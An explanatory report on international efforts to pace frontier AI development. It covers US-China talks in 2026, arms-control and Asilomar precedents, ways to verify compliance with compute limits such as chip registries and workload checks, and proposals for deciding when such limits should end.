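The levels are harder to rank by how easy they are to check. A pause is simpler to inspect than a speed limit, but a country that cheats on a pause gains far more than one that slightly exceeds a speed limit, so inspectors would have to be much more confident that they had missed nothing. Level 2 also leaves out models that a company never releases.

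### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American government has rejected a pause. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2026). The Center, a think tank, wanted the administration to test whether China would cooperate. Bessent's argument works against a unilateral pause but not against a mutual one. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue from March 2026, satirizes the confusion between the two. One speaker keeps proposing a pause that both countries would monitor, and the other keeps replying that America can't pause alone. The first speaker also suggests that China has more reason to want a pause, because it is behind.

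China's public statements don't show whether it would accept a limit on the speed of AI development. Before the September summit in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the summit, Xi Jinping spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). This was more cautious than Trump's message, but a government can call for human control without accepting any limit on speed. China has also put forward a global action plan on AI and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, so it seems to care a great deal about having a say in the rules.

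The two presidents did agree on some small steps. In September they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to the White House summary reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Before their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a start on Amodei's level 2, though neither country would have to run the tests.

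After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement appears to go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the two governments described the meeting differently. Bessent said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua mentioned only security risks and human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither account defines a major action, and an outside observer can't see whether a person or a program approved a strike.

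### Seeking cooperation while restricting chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. At the meeting, the leaders still promised to cooperate more on AI.

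Amodei wants both the cooperation and the restrictions. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him arguing that democracies must keep their lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". If the lead grows over the next three to five years, he expects both sides to have more room to negotiate. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Aditya Sinha says Amodei never resolves the tension between the two aims, and points out that his essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

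In an article that Alberto quotes, the newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back and complained that his plan would shut the country out of governing AI. Even people who accept Amodei's account of the threat may doubt how he presents it. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Falcucci thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". He would instead stress what both countries stand to lose.

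The terms are probably a bigger problem than the tone. Under Amodei's plan, China would accept limits on its AI while the chip controls stayed in place, and would get only safety in return. The United States could offer to relax the controls as China complied, but that would give up some of the lead that Amodei wants to protect. If the United States waits until its lead is larger, China will have less to bargain with and more reason to see any limit as a way to keep it in second place. Chip controls also make inspection harder, because a company that has smuggled chips will want to hide them from inspectors.

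### Four agreements that did specify steps

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread resistance to antibiotics or genes linked to cancer. About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 and replaced most of the halt with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria that could barely survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded.

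Asilomar had no inspectors of the kind arms treaties use. But few laboratories could do the work, scientists wanted to publish it, and many depended on public grants, so a secret experiment offered little reward. The halt was also short, and many scientists feared that politicians would impose something worse. The comparison with AI is weakest on money, since scientific rivals sometimes hold back but commercial rivals rarely do, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Genentech, one of the first companies built on recombinant DNA, was founded a year after the conference.

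The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests from far away by their radioactive debris and the waves they sent through air and water. Underground tests were harder to identify because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for them, the Soviet Union offered two or three, and the treaty left underground tests out. Both governments wanted to calm public fear of fallout and reduce tension after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and both could keep improving their weapons through underground tests. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. China refused to join and tested its first bomb in 1964.

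The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a five-year agreement in 1972 that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and capped those on submarines. Satellites could count silos and submarines, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Both could accept the cap because they kept enough missiles to deter an attack and avoided the expense of building many more. But the agreement did not limit warheads. The two sides began to fit several to each missile, so their arsenals kept growing while they complied. Under SALT II, signed in 1979, if a type of missile had ever been tested with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, which avoided the need to look inside each one.

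The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further and eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The parties had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. A total ban is easier to check than a cap, because even a single missile is a violation. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles, inspected each other's bases at short notice and stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in each country. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and remove American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Both countries kept their long-range missiles, as well as shorter-range ones on ships and aircraft. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of building a banned missile and complaining that the treaty did not bind China.

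Each agreement let the parties continue much of what they valued most. Biologists continued most of their research, and governments went on testing bombs, adding warheads or keeping other missiles. A rule against using AI for biological weapons would fit this pattern, but a limit on recursive self-improvement would restrict the work the leading companies and their governments now value most. These precedents therefore give less reason to hope for Amodei's upper levels.

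### Counting missiles and measuring progress

A missile silo stays in one place for years, and two countries looking at the same photograph will usually agree on how many silos it shows. Miscounting 1,000 silos by ten hardly changes the military balance. The number of launchers is also a reasonable, if imperfect, measure of the danger, because a state needs a launcher to fire a missile.

Satellites cannot measure how fast AI is improving itself because, as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Inspectors would need a company's internal data, and even with Anthropic's, METR could only narrow its estimate to between 1.5 and 2.8 times the old pace. A state that wanted to exceed a limit of twice the old pace could use that uncertainty to dispute almost any finding.

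The INF inspectors could also wait outside the factory gate and check whether anything leaving was large enough to be a banned missile, without learning how the factory designed its products. AI inspectors would lack that advantage, because to measure how fast a company improves its models, they need to see the unreleased models and research methods that the company most wants to protect. A Chinese inspector with METR's access to Anthropic could report whether Anthropic was complying, but might also take home ideas that helped Chinese developers catch up.

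States could follow the SALT II counting rule and limit something they can observe as a proxy for what worries them. For example, a rule might assume that any large group of AI chips is being used to train a more capable model unless its owner proves otherwise. It would cover many harmless uses, just as SALT II counted some missiles as having more warheads than they carried. Amodei also concedes that companies may be able to get around limits on inputs.

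### How inspectors could check AI developers

Researchers have proposed four main ways to check compliance, which would work best in combination.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness in 2025 and 2026 | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns advanced chips and where they are | Manufacturers have sales records and some location software, but no international registry exists | Smuggled chips and chips from countries outside the agreement |
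| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a site has and how much power it uses | Satellites can find large sites, but visits need an agreement | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Workload check | Whether chips ran the computation their owner declared | Researchers have designs and early tests | Chips that nobody declared |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and attempts to deceive inspectors | Available now, with better legal protection in some places than others | Projects whose staff are loyal, frightened or unaware of the breach |

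*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concluded that states could eventually use six largely independent kinds of checks, some built into chips and some relying on people. But engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the technologies. This was still broadly true in July 2026, when the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for help developing such tools.

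A chip registry is the most developed idea for checking compliance. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so regulators could record each chip at the factory and require owners to report when they sell or move it. They could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia developed optional location software in late 2025. The hardest part would be finding chips already in circulation. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in the previous year, but the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

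How many missing chips would matter depends on the compute limit. The next table compares the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues with one 1,000 times higher. It assumes that an H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
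| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9½ months |

To enforce the lower ceiling, inspectors would have to find groups of about 1,000 chips, which might use a megawatt or two of power and fit in an ordinary commercial building. To enforce the higher one, they could concentrate on sites with tens of thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide from satellites and electricity companies. A stricter limit gives more protection if everyone complies, but compliance is much harder to check. The difficulty of finding small groups of chips also explains why Scher and colleagues would let people keep only 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

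Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to know what the owners are using them for. In one proposed workload check, a developer regularly saves copies of its model during training, along with a record of the data and code. Inspectors choose some of the intervals between copies at random, repeat the computation on chips they trust and compare the results. If the developer has lied about 5% of the intervals, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. Large training runs do not always give the same result twice, so inspectors would have to decide how big a difference to tolerate. The checks would also have to keep the developer's secrets from the inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider the risk justified.

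Whistleblowers can reveal things that chips don't record, such as an executive's instruction to move a project to an undeclared site. California law already protects them, but an engineer in China who reported a secret state project to foreign inspectors would take a much greater risk. So would an American working on a classified project. An agreement could offer informants asylum and money, but neither government is likely to welcome rewarding its own employees for talking to the other side.

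A more ambitious design would give each signatory a digital key to the others' data centres, so any one of them could stop the chips by withholding its key. Signatories could then respond to breaches as well as detect them. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which Lennart Finke of ETH Zurich presented at a workshop in July 2026, assumes that states won't have this power. Without it, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and would be more willing to stay in the agreement if they could see how it might end.

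### Deciding when a limit should end

Finke's paper is about how an agreement to restrict AI should end, which has received much less attention than the restrictions themselves. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap the computation used in training, and asks what should allow them to raise the cap. Earlier treaties offer little help, because none of the eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment that Finke examined has specific criteria for deciding that it has achieved its purpose and can end. They mostly set out how a country can withdraw before then.

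He judges possible conditions by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have worked before. Accuracy matters most to him. The table gives his accuracy and verifiability ratings for five of these conditions.

| What would end or relax the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
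| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers prepare to race as soon as it arrives |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone causes incidents to keep the limit in place |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | A state whose participation is essential refuses to join |
| Enough progress on safety and society's readiness | High | Medium | States disagree with the experts about what is enough |
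| Nothing, unless all parties consent | Medium | High | The limit outlasts the danger |

Progress on safety is the most natural condition for ending a pause, but states that support a pause may want it for different reasons. One might fear losing control of AI, while another worries more about mass unemployment or a rival's weapons. If researchers learn to control powerful models, the first government will think the pause has succeeded, but the second will see little progress on its main concerns. An expert council could not settle this with better science, because the governments disagree about which harms matter most.

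Governments could also agree on all the facts and still choose different dates for resuming development. Suppose two governments accept that resuming now would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that safety research halves the chance every two years. A government willing to accept 10% would resume after two years, while one that insisted on 1% would wait more than eight and a half. The first may regard the longer wait as unreasonable because it expects to give up growth and medical advances in the meantime, and the second may think the first is reckless.

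Each country's competitive position gives it another reason to prefer a particular way of ending a cap. Finke puts China about seven months behind the United States. Under a cap, a follower can catch up by improving its algorithms, but when the cap rises, the country with the most chips can benefit first. The United States might therefore prefer an early end or a safety test that its own companies could pass first, while China might want to wait until its chip industry had grown. Each could defend its preference on safety grounds, but its rival would have good reason to be suspicious.

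Finke proposes that the agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the deadline, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. States would not have to settle the hardest question before signing. However, the country most eager to resume development would have an advantage, because it could reject every proposal, refuse an extension and wait for the deadline. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place until conditions such as an expert consensus on alignment were met. That would give a similar advantage to the country that most wants to continue the pause.

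Finke's plan would also let states leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened their interests. Four months is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If an outsider began to build one, the signatories would have some time to respond. Similar clauses have caused trouble before. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many countries still don't accept North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Finke would leave the clause out if every country able to develop frontier AI had signed.

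*Every Debate On Pausing AI* suggests agreeing in advance on a "red line" that would start the pause and "green lines" that would end it. The two governments might compromise more easily while the pause was still hypothetical, because each would know less about which ending would favour it. They would still have to define the green lines, which is as difficult as judging a safety case. A practical compromise might be to raise the cap in small steps and lower it again if inspectors found a serious problem, which would make mistakes easier to correct.
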